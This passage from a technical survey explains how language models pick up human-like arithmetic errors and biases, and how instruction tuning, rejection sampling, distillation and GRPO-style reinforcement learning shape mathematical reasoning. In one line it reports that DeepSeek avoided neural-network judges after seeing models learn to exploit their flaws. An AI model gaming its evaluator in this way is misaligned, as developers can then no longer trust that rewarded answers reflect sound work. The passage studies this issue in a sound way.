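The researchers tested the planning step with two kinds of problem, transfers and comparisons. Young children find it fairly easy to work out how many apples Alice has left if she has 5 and gives 3 to Bob. They find it harder to work out how many apples Bob has if Alice has 5 and he has 3 fewer, although both answers come from 5 − 3. The researchers tested the last step with three-digit problems that did or did not involve carrying, which means moving a digit from one column to the next (or borrowing one, in subtraction). Borrowing is part of the reason children find 22 − 3 harder than 5 − 3.

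The table shows the percentage accuracy of LLaMA2 70B and its post-trained chat version. The models had to answer immediately in the direct condition and were prompted to think step by step in the other.

| Type of problem | Base, direct | Chat, direct | Base, step by step | Chat, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent wording | 24.0 | 16.4 | 40.2 | 82.8 |
| Inconsistent wording | 16.2 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 61.4 |
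| Transfer | 45.4 | 32.4 | 63.8 | 99.0 |
| Comparison | 26.8 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 76.2 |
| No carrying | 95.2 | 96.4 | 68.6 | 97.0 |
| Carrying | 96.2 | 97.0 | 67.6 | 95.8 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the chat version was more than twice as accurate as the base model, but it still did much worse when the wording was inconsistent. The gap was 16.2 percentage points in the base model and 21.4 in the chat version, but the share of correct answers lost to inconsistent wording was smaller in the chat version, at 26% compared with 40%. Whether post-training made the bias worse therefore depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gap was larger after post-training in four of the five models that the researchers tested in both versions. The exception was Mixtral, whose gap shrank from 20.2 to 13.8 points.

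Across all models and both kinds of prompt, 20 of the 23 differences between consistent and inconsistent wording were statistically significant. Greater general ability didn't reliably remove the effect. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no gap, but GPT-4 Turbo had a gap of 18 points. Like children, the models also did better on transfer problems than on comparison problems in nearly every case.

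The carry effect was almost absent, with one significant result in 23 tests. Opedal and colleagues think the training data are the most plausible explanation for these results. If people find inconsistent wording awkward, they probably write fewer problems that use it, so models are trained on fewer of them. The researchers couldn't check the models' actual training data, so they counted problems in three well-known public collections. They found 260 transfer problems and 18 comparison problems, of which 15 were consistent and 3 inconsistent. These counts fit the explanation, but the numbers of consistent and inconsistent problems are very small.

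If this explanation is right, models may show no carry effect because problems with and without carrying are about equally common in text. Models may also do arithmetic without having to keep the extra digit in mind, which is part of what makes carrying hard for people. Opedal and colleagues also consider whether models and people process the text of a problem in similar ways, but they find this less plausible.

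If their explanation is right, the bias comes from which problems people choose to write, not from wrong answers in the training text. It would then resemble the weakness on rare tasks that McCoy and colleagues found, and adding more problems with inconsistent wording might reduce it.

However, the researchers recorded only whether each answer was right, so we don't know whether the models that failed on a problem like the one about desks tended to answer 49. They also didn't have the problems from most of the studies with children, so they could test whether models and children share a difficulty but not whether it is equally large in both.

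### Students' favourite wrong answers

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared the wrong answers chosen by models and students. It used 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six subject areas, including 807 in mathematics. Each question had one right option and three wrong ones, and at least 50 students had answered it. The students were right 60.5% of the time on average, and 58.9% in mathematics. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

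In one format, the prompt contained the question and all four options, and the researchers took the most probable letter as the model's answer. When this answer was wrong, it matched the students' most common wrong choice 49.2% to 59.3% of the time, depending on the model. Picking a wrong option at random would match it a third of the time. In the other format, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers calculated how probable the text of each option was as a continuation. The match rate was then 38.7% to 43.7%, which isn't far above chance.

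The correlations show the same difference. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. For the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.28 to 0.37 with letters and 0.13 to 0.18 with the text of the options.

Liu and colleagues point out that the letter format is closer to what students do, since students compare the options with each other. But much of the agreement then depends on the model being shown the options. The writer of a good multiple-choice question has already worked out which mistakes students are likely to make, so a model that prefers one of these wrong options might never have produced it without the list.

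Larger models made far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were slightly more like the students'. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong, and 51.6% of its wrong answers matched the students' most common wrong option. The largest got 435 wrong, and 59.3% matched. Matching errors therefore fell by about 72%, from roughly 920 to 260, while other errors fell by about 79%.

Instruction-tuned versions generally matched the students' preferences among wrong answers more closely than base versions did, as measured by correlation. Instruction tuning may still reduce the number of mistakes. Liu and colleagues don't report results for mathematics alone, and three quarters of the questions were on other subjects, so their study is weaker evidence about mathematical mistakes than the other two.

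*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) found less agreement. It tested chat models for known human biases, and most of their wrong answers did not come from those biases. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 21.7% of its responses. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave human-like responses, right or wrong, in only 8.3% of cases. The studies may disagree partly because they tested models of different strength. In Hagendorff and Fabi's results, intuitive errors were most common in models of intermediate strength, because the weakest models were wrong in unpredictable ways and the strongest were nearly always right.

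### What a base model's wrong answer means

Chan and colleagues object that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at the right one. This objection applies to all three studies, though not equally. They compare testing a base model's reasoning to testing how well a program predicts a patient's gender when developers trained it to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If the program did worse with older patients, this wouldn't show that such programs have a bias about gender, because nobody trained this one to predict gender.

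Chan and colleagues also found deliberate mistakes in the pretraining data of an Olmo model, including a wrong solution to a probability problem, presented as a mistake to avoid. If a base model imitates such a passage, a program that reads only the first letter of its answer will count the answer as a failed attempt.

The objection affects the results for BLOOM and LLaMA 7B, but not the result for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to answer questions. An article about the bat-and-ball puzzle may well begin by saying that the ball seems to cost 10 cents, and then explain why it doesn't. A base model that predicts such an article would give the intuitive error first. Wen and colleagues' method of comparing probabilities deals with outputs that stray from the question, but it doesn't rule out this explanation for the errors.

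The objection weakens Opedal and colleagues' comparison between base and chat models more than it weakens the other two studies. The rise from 40.2% to 82.8% may reflect better reasoning, but it may also reflect a stronger tendency to follow the prompt. Their carry test provides some evidence of the latter. On its one-step problems, the base version of LLaMA2 70B got about 95% right when it had to answer at once, but only about 68% when the prompt told it to think step by step. The chat version stayed close to 97% in both conditions. The base model could evidently do these calculations, so its lower score with step-by-step prompting probably came from the text it wrote before answering.

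The gap between consistent and inconsistent wording is a much more reliable finding. Both problems in a pair had the same kind of prompt, so a base model that sometimes failed to attempt an answer should have lost about as many points on one as on the other. Chan and colleagues warn that findings about base models may not carry over to post-trained ones, but here the researchers tested both, and the chat models also had the gap.

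The objection partly applies to Liu and colleagues' results. They counted only the four options, so a model couldn't produce unrelated text, but the probability of a letter might still come partly from texts that discuss wrong options. This probably isn't the main reason the models matched students, since the match was generally stronger in the instruction-tuned versions.

Evidence also suggests that base models attempt answers much of the time. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt contained no solved examples. The instruction-tuned LLaMA3-70B scored 32.7% lower than the base version. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the base models used a special decoding method that brings out step-by-step reasoning. Still, a model couldn't score well on these problems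 unless most of its outputs were answers to them.

Chan and colleagues accept that base models' scores can help developers predict how well the models will do after post-training. They also don't expect base models to be free of errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even well-trained base models can be expected to make them. The dispute is over whether to call those errors faulty reasoning.

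### Teaching a model a misconception

None of these studies controlled the models' training data, so they can't show how a particular mistake gets from text into a model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* by training models on algebra mistakes. They wrote a program that generates 16 types of linear equations and solves each equation either correctly or with one of 20 student misconceptions taken from research on how pupils learn algebra.

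A common mistake is to multiply only the first term in a bracket. For the equation 5x = 2(x + 6), the correct next step is 5x = 2x + 12, which gives x = 4. A pupil with this misconception writes 5x = 2x + 6 and gets x = 2. Every step after the mistake is correct, so the wrong answer comes from one faulty rule.

The researchers used three small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They call these base models, but all three had already been instruction-tuned. They first trained each model on 2,000 correct solutions for every type of equation, until it solved at least 90% of the equations. Then they trained it on 100 to 3,200 examples of a single misconception.

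The models learned the misconceptions but also applied them too widely. As a model got better at reproducing a mistake, it got worse at equations to which the mistake doesn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely solved this problem. For most misconceptions, one correct solution for every four faulty ones was enough for the model to keep the misconception and recover most of its accuracy on the other equations.

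Models trained on ten misconceptions at once, by contrast, became steadily better at reproducing all ten with 100 to 800 examples of each, while their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on several kinds of mistake helps a model to tell correct steps from faulty ones. With only 80 examples of each, though, the models reached 90% accuracy in reproducing just one of the ten misconceptions. Models may therefore barely learn a mistake that seldom appears in text.

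The most important factor was whether the examples included the steps. When the researchers trained the models on final answers alone, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, and some less than 1% of the time, even with up to 1,600 examples. Many different mistakes could lead to an answer of x = 2, so the answer alone doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

This experiment shows that a model can learn a human mistake from written examples and still solve the same problems correctly. It doesn't show how often this happens in pretraining, where the data are far more varied and the model doesn't begin with thousands of correct solutions. If the result holds there too, a list of wrong answers on a web page should do little harm, but a forum post in which a pupil writes out every step of a faulty solution could do more.

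## Instruction tuning and training on worked solutions

The algebra models learned their misconceptions through supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example responses. Most developers begin post-training with the same method. The method doesn't favour correct mathematics over incorrect mathematics, so what a model learns depends on the examples.

### How instruction tuning works

Each example in instruction tuning pairs an instruction with a good response. For the apples problem, the instruction would be the cafeteria question, and the response might be "23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, so it has 9 apples". The instructions cover many subjects. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks for a child-friendly explanation of university statistics, and the response begins with a bag of coloured candies.

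A chat template then joins each pair into one piece of text, with the special markers in place, and the loss counts only the tokens of the response:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the instruction with its markers, and yₜ is the token at position t in the response. The sum includes every response token but leaves out the instruction tokens, which developers call masking the instruction. The question still affects training because every probability in the sum depends on x, but training doesn't make the model better at writing questions.

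The markers change which text the model imitates. Chan and colleagues note that they shouldn't appear in the pretraining text, so the model learns what follows them only from the tuning examples, where every response is supposed to be a success. Like a careful student's name at the top of a worksheet, the markers make right answers more likely to come next without adding any mathematics. Chan and colleagues argue that this is why correctness is a fair test of an instruction-tuned model but not of a base model.

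But, as in pretraining, the loss doesn't depend on whether a response is true, so only the people or programs that choose the responses can check that.

*Orca 2* (2023) adds that instruction tuning can teach a model how to solve a task without necessarily teaching it new knowledge, so what the model learned in pretraining still limits it. This can't be a strict rule, since the algebra models learned new false rules from a few hundred examples each. The claim is more plausible for broad instruction tuning, where each piece of mathematics may appear only a few times.

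### Effects on written reasoning

Many early instruction sets consisted mostly of tasks with short answers. The loss then favours models that answer at once, which could weaken the habit of writing out steps. Google's Flan 2022 collection, which Chung and colleagues first used to tune the PaLM model, therefore included some examples with a chain of thought. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tested how much these examples contributed. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on the collection, which has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples, and then repeated the tuning without the chain-of-thought examples. These are the scores with no solved examples in the prompt:

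| Test | Tuned with chain-of-thought examples | Tuned without them |
|---|---|---|
| Five sets of reasoning problems | 35.8 | 28.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with written reasoning | 33.9 | 18.2 |
| Tasks included in the tuning | 73.8 | 73.3 |

Longpre and colleagues found that leaving chain-of-thought examples out of the tuning data nearly halved a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that the data didn't include. Leaving them out made almost no difference on tasks the model had trained on. The comparison didn't include the untuned model, so it shows that the examples help but not whether tuning without them makes a model reason worse than before.

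A small number of such examples may be enough. *OPT-IML* (2022) varied their share in the tuning data of a 30-billion-parameter model and found that 1% gave the largest gains overall. Larger shares gave smaller gains on several kinds of task.

Training on answers alone can still suppress reasoning in much newer models. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that write a long chain of thought between special markers before they answer. The researchers tuned them on chemistry questions whose responses contained a short explanation and an answer, but no chain of thought between the markers. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete chain of thought on only 60% of a sample of GSM8K problems. It got 98% of those problems right and 80% of the whole sample, so it was right on about 53% of the rest. The rest may have been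 harder problems, but the model had apparently kept much of its ability and used it less often.

Part of the drop comes from how the loss treats missing reasoning. By default, the template for Qwen3-8B inserted an empty reasoning block before each training answer, and the loss counted that block, so the model learned to write empty blocks. When Twist and colleagues left the block out of the loss, the model kept reasoning on most GSM8K problems and still learned some chemistry. The results varied between models. Nemotron-7B kept its chain of thought on GSM8K even with ordinary tuning, while Olmo-3-7B often broke off its reasoning midway with every remedy the researchers tried.

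Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions also give little support to the idea that tuning generally destroys mathematical ability. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, the base version of LLaMA3-70B was far ahead of the tuned one on GSM8K when the prompt contained no solved examples, but only 3.9 points ahead when it contained eight. Eight examples could hardly have restored an ability that the tuned model had lost. On 500 problems from MATH, tuning helped small models a lot, raising LLaMA3-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, but the much larger Kimi-K2 scored about 94% in both versions.

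These scores are pass@20, so they are weak evidence of how dependable a model is. They also depend on the grading program. The base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version on the MATH problems by 10.8 points with one program but by only 0.8 points with another.

### Human biases before and after tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning often strengthened three well-known human biases in models' decisions and logic, although training a model to imitate good responses might be expected to reduce human errors.

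The certainty effect is people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. Given a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the first, which is worth $800 on average compared with $750. If the chances rise to 80% and 100%, the first is still worth more on average, at $3,200 compared with $3,000, but many people take the sure $3,000.

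The decoy effect occurs when an option that nobody should choose changes the choice between two others. Suppose one phone is cheap and basic and another is expensive and good. Adding a third phone that is worse than the good one and costs more makes people more likely to buy the good one.

Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent" don't imply that some diamonds are transparent, but people may accept the argument because they know the conclusion is true.

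The researchers measured a bias by comparing questions that contain its trigger with similar questions that don't. If a model picks the option favoured by the bias on 90% of questions in the first group and 70% in the second, its score is 0.20. A score of 1 is the strongest possible human-like bias, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction.

For the certainty effect, the original GPT-3 scored 0.00, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 scored 0.24, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. Tuning raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29. The belief scores rose in all three model families, but the decoy scores were mixed. In T5, the score for a decoy that favours the more expensive product fell from 0.02 to −0.18, because the tuned model already chose that product nearly every time without a decoy.

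A base model can have a bias score near zero without reasoning well. In the decoy tests, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were, and a model that ignores the content of a question can't be misled by it. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also had stronger belief bias. The weakest models in Hagendorff and Fabi's study likewise made few intuitive errors.

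The method may also have exaggerated the difference between base and tuned models. Itzhak and colleagues usually scored the base models by comparing the probabilities of listed answers, but scored the tuned models on their written answers. When they gave the base version of Mistral a few solved examples on unrelated topics, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. At least in this case, tuning wasn't necessary for the bias to appear. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

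To separate the two sources of bias, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, needed models that tuning had changed in different ways. They chose OLMo-7B, whose developers had tuned it on a set of conversations called Tulu-2, and T5-11B, whose tuned version had learned from Flan. The scores before and after the original tuning were:

| Bias | OLMo-7B, base | OLMo-7B, tuned | T5-11B, base | T5-11B, tuned |
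|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The belief-bias score for valid arguments is high if the model accepts them more readily when the conclusion is believable than when the argument is about made-up things. The score for invalid arguments is high if the model rejects them more readily when the conclusion is unbelievable. Tuning raised the score for invalid arguments in both models, but it raised the score for valid arguments in one model and lowered it in the other.

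The researchers then swapped the data, tuning each base model on both Tulu-2 and Flan. They did this three times on each dataset with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. The biases should be similar among models tuned on the same data if the tuning data cause them, and among models with the same pretraining if pretraining does.

Pretraining explained the pattern better than the tuning data did. The researchers measured how well the models clustered, using a score that is close to 1 when groups are tight and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by tuning data, and 0.014 at random. For the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive scores, even after training on the other model's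 data.

A value of 0.104 still means the groups overlap a lot. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the pretraining text may not explain the difference between them. The tuning may also have been unusually weak, since the researchers reduced Flan to 350,000 examples and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. But they found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned in full, which makes weak tuning a less likely explanation.

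The two studies are compatible if pretraining gives a model a tendency that tuning then makes visible or shifts. Itzhak and colleagues propose this in the later study, but they infer the tendency rather than observe it directly, because the base models' scores were close to zero. None of the 32 biases concerns arithmetic, so LLaMA 7B's errors on the price puzzles remain the more direct evidence about mathematics.

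### Learning from one's own correct solutions

Ordinary instruction data contain too few worked solutions to teach much mathematics, and paying people to write more is expensive. A cheaper way is to have the model attempt many problems with known answers and train it on the attempts that succeed. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) sets out the usual version of this method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each problem, the model produces K solutions, and a program keeps those whose final answer is correct and discards the rest. If the model gives a solution y the probability p(y), then a solution that passes the filter has the probability

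p(y) / P(right answer)

among the kept solutions, where P(right answer) is the model's total chance of getting the problem right. Training on the kept solutions moves the model toward these higher probabilities.

Unlike imitation, this method uses information about what is true, because the filter needs an answer key. It can therefore correct an error that most of a model's solutions share, which majority voting can't do. Even if most solutions give the ball's price as 10 cents, the filter keeps only those that give 5. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics made shared errors on some problems, often reaching nearly the same wrong answer. The filter can help with those problems only if the model occasionally gets them right.

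In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed an early form of the method using GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, had the model attempt every training problem, and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for a solution that led there. They removed the hint before training, so that the solution looked as if the model had found it on its own. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on both sets of solutions, used it to attempt all the problems again, and repeated the cycle until the results stopped improving.

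GPT-J's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% to 10.7% after training on solutions to fewer than 30% of the problems. Training on the final answers to all the problems gave only 5.8%. The hints made little difference on GSM8K, but they sped up learning on addition problems, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

The method works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 solved too few addition problems for the cycle to begin. Zelikman and colleagues also suggest that a majority vote could replace the answer key for problems without known answers. That would reintroduce the shared errors, since the filter would then keep solutions that arrive at 10 cents.

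*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used counting puzzles in which a model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers, then computes a result such as a sum. The base model Qwen3-4B attempted each of 100 training puzzles 192 times. Hard puzzles made up about a third of a mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions, or 7%, so most of the training was on puzzles the model could already solve.

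With greedy decoding, accuracy on new puzzles was 67.3% before training and 65.9% to 69.6% afterwards, depending on the training set. With sampling at temperature 1, it rose from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. The training seems to have made the model's better solutions more frequent without changing its most likely ones much. Even this gain may have little to do with reasoning, because in a separate run Chaudhry rewarded the model just for stating a final answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy with sampling reached 60.3%.

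*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), by contrast, reports that training a model on its own correct solutions greatly improved its greedy accuracy. The trained model solved 60.1% of the easy and medium problems in one run and 55.7% in another. Chaudhry's study used only 100 training problems and one artificial task, so its results may apply more to small training sets than to the method in general.

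### Learning from stronger models

A stronger model can often supply correct solutions to problems that a weaker model never solves. In distillation, developers collect the stronger model's solutions and train the weaker one to reproduce them, with the same loss as in instruction tuning. The Instella-Math model in *Instella* (2025) went through two such stages before reinforcement learning. Its developers trained it first on a broad set of mathematical problems and solutions, and then on 1.4 million long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models. To fit these longer solutions, they raised the maximum length of a text from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 for the second stage.

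Recent collections can run to millions of solutions. *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 7.5 million, written by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They cover 85,000 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a site for competition mathematics, and 262,000 from Stack Exchange. After training on this set, Qwen3-8B got every question right on the 2024 and 2025 AIME when it could run Python programs and the researchers took a majority vote over 16 attempts. A small model can now be very strong at competition mathematics, though both the programs and the voting contributed to this score.

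*K2-Horizon* (2026) started from about 250 million different problems, with solutions by Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. But a count of problems can be misleading. The team selected 8.1 million of the hardest, judged by the length of gpt-oss-120b's solution, and found that 4.5 million of them were about whether a large number was prime. They removed these and kept the other 3.6 million.

Very small training sets can also work. *LIMO* (2025) trained a model on 817 carefully chosen problems with detailed solutions, which raised its score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 45.3% to 66.8%. In the paper's comparison, much larger sets gave worse results, so the choice of problems and the quality of the solutions mattered more than the number of examples.

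Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 training questions for their difficulty, variety and quality. The solutions came from Google's Gemini, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead. The tuned model solved 50% of the questions on the 2024 AIME. Its score rose to 57% when the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it from finishing too early, which often led it to check and correct its work. The extra 7 points, about two more right answers out of 30, therefore came from longer reasoning during the test, not from training.

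A thousand examples seem too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability. But s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show what pretraining alone provided.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Nearly all the filters described here check only the final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so these filters would keep the solution along with its false rule. Training on such steps could do real damage, because the algebra models learned misconceptions far better from written steps than from answers alone.

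How often it happens depends on how hard the problem is and how easy the answer is to guess. Let s be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, and assume that these always reach the right answer. Let g be the chance that a faulty solution reaches it anyway. The share of faulty solutions among those the filter keeps is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

Suppose that a model reasons soundly in only 10% of its attempts at a problem. If the answer could be any of many numbers, and unsound reasoning reaches the correct one 2% of the time (g = 2%), about 15% of the kept solutions are faulty. For a yes-or-no question, where g is about 50%, 82% are faulty. If the model reasons soundly in 90% of its attempts, these figures fall to 0.2% and 5%. Faulty reasoning is therefore most common in the solutions to hard problems, which developers also want most. Questions about whether a number is prime,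 which are common in *K2-Horizon*, have only two possible answers, so their kept solutions are especially likely to be faulty.

Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem in practice. GPT-J could get about 20% of five-option multiple-choice questions right by chance. Some of its correct answers came with circular reasoning, which stated that the answer must have a certain property and asserted, without giving a reason, that the chosen option had it. When they raised the sampling temperature to collect more solutions, more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, the written working gradually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

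Researchers sometimes treat a right answer as proof that the reasoning behind it is correct. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls its training data strictly correct chains of thought, although the filter removed only those with wrong answers. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to the same problems. It argues that, since every solution reached the right answer, any difference in results must come from the structure of the reasoning rather than its correctness. But one model's solutions could contain more faulty steps than the other's.

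Some wrong steps are useful, though. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that as more steps were deleted from the training solutions, accuracy fell until it was no better than before training. The paper concludes that a model needs examples of running into errors and dead ends, going back and checking the work, which polished textbook solutions usually leave out. A filter that checks only the final answer can keep both mistakes that a later step corrects, which are worth learning from, and mistakes that happen not to affect the answer, which are not.

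## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning throws away every solution with a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains on these solutions, making them less probable, and it repeats the cycle of attempting and checking thousands of times.

### The training loop

At each training step, the model samples several solutions to each problem in a small batch, and a program usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make higher-reward solutions more probable and the others less probable, and the updated model attempts the next batch. Researchers call this on-policy training because the solutions always come from a recent copy of the model.

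The target is different from that of imitation. If only 30% of the texts about the bat-and-ball puzzle say 5 cents, pretraining favours a model that says so 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward,

J = Σ p(a) R(a),

where p(a) is the probability that the model gives the answer a, and R(a) is the reward for that answer. Only 5 cents earns a reward, so J is simply the probability of that answer, and it is highest when the model gives it every time. It makes no difference how many people get the puzzle wrong. But the reward still ignores the steps, so an unsound or unreadable solution can earn as much as a sound and clear one.

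This kind of training depends on a reliable way to check answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models on mathematical problems whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The model had to write its answer in a set format, and fixed rules compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges in long training runs.

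But fixed rules can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In tests of 450 training steps for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), checking answers with a language model gave results on science and mathematics 2.0% better on average than checking them with a standard rule-based program.

### One update with GRPO

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with others for the same problem. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished solution will earn. DeepSeek's researchers argue that this prediction is especially hard for a long chain of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In a comparison on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO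 with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages therefore seem to be that it needs less computing power and less tuning.

For a group of G solutions, the advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training then changes the parameters to increase

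J = (1/G) Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the probability of solution i under the changed model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β is the weight of this penalty.

Suppose a model attempts the bat-and-ball puzzle eight times, and two solutions end in 5 cents and six in 10 cents. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. All the ratios start at 1, so the first update pushes the log-probability of each solution in proportion to its advantage. Each right solution is pushed up three times as strongly as each wrong one is pushed down. The update therefore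 makes 5 cents more likely, even though most of the solutions ended in 10 cents.

Clipping stops one batch of solutions from changing the model too much. With ε = 0.2, making a right solution more probable no longer increases J once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and making a wrong solution less probable no longer increases J once its probability falls to 0.8 times its old value.

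Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If only one of the eight solutions were right, its advantage would be +2.65.

### Problems that are too hard to learn from

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. All the advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all eight are right, because every reward again equals the mean.

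This makes hard problems very inefficient to train on. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one right solution (1 − 0.99^8), so more than nine groups in ten are wasted. Groups of 16 raise the chance to 15% and groups of 32 to 28%, but they take two and four times as much compute to generate.

Figures from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) show how common this would be. Qwen3-4B-Base attempted 90 AIME problems 32 times each and was right in 7.7% of attempts. Its pass@8 was 22.3%, so about 78% of groups of eight would contain no right solution. If every problem had the same 7.7% chance of success, only 53% of groups would fail completely. But the successes were concentrated on a few problems, and the model never solved two thirds of the 90.

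One remedy is to choose problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does this by selecting problems whose success rates fall within a fixed range. As the model improves, problems that it used to fail every time move into this range, so training gets harder without anyone ordering the problems by difficulty.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that hard problems can also do harm by making a model explore less. When the model tries unfamiliar approaches to these problems, it mostly fails, and training then makes those approaches less probable. To counter this, they first use reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to break a problem into simpler sub-questions. The copy receives a reward if at least one attempt that uses its sub-questions reaches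 the right answer.

The sub-questions then serve as hints in training the main model. When its average reward on a problem is too low, it attempts the problem again with the hints. It then learns from its correct solutions with the hints removed, much as GPT-J did in the work of Zelikman and colleagues, though its hints, unlike GPT-J's, don't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues noticed that some of these solutions weren't rigorous because they ignored cases that the hints didn't mention, so they added a different prompt to these examples to limit the effect on how the model normally reasons.

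### Later changes to GRPO

DAPO is a widely used successor to GRPO with four main changes, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out beside the original:

- DAPO clips the ratio at 0.8 and 1.28 instead of using the same margin on both sides. This gives good solutions more room to become probable, which matters most for rare steps. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% in one round of updates instead of 1.2% before clipping takes effect.
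- Dynamic sampling leaves out groups in which all the solutions are right or all are wrong, and replaces them with groups from other problems. This repairs the waste in each batch, but the model still learns nothing from a problem that it never solves.
- DAPO gives every token in a group the same weight. In practice, GRPO works token by token and first averages over each solution, so each token in a wrong solution of 5,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the push of a token in a wrong solution of 500. Long failures therefore get off lightly.
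- DAPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference copy. DeepSeek had already weakened this penalty by giving it a weight of only 0.001 and replacing the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps.

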